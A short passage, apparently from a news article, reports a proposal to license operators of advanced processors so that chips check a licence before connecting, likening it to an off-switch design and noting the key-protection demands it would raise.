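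Foster told MIT Technology Review that next year he will propose requiring operators of advanced processors to hold licences, with each processor checking its licence before it connects. That would resemble the off-switch in Petrie's design. It would require the kind of control over a chip's functions that the June text avoids, and probably stronger protection for the keys than today's chips have been shown to provide.
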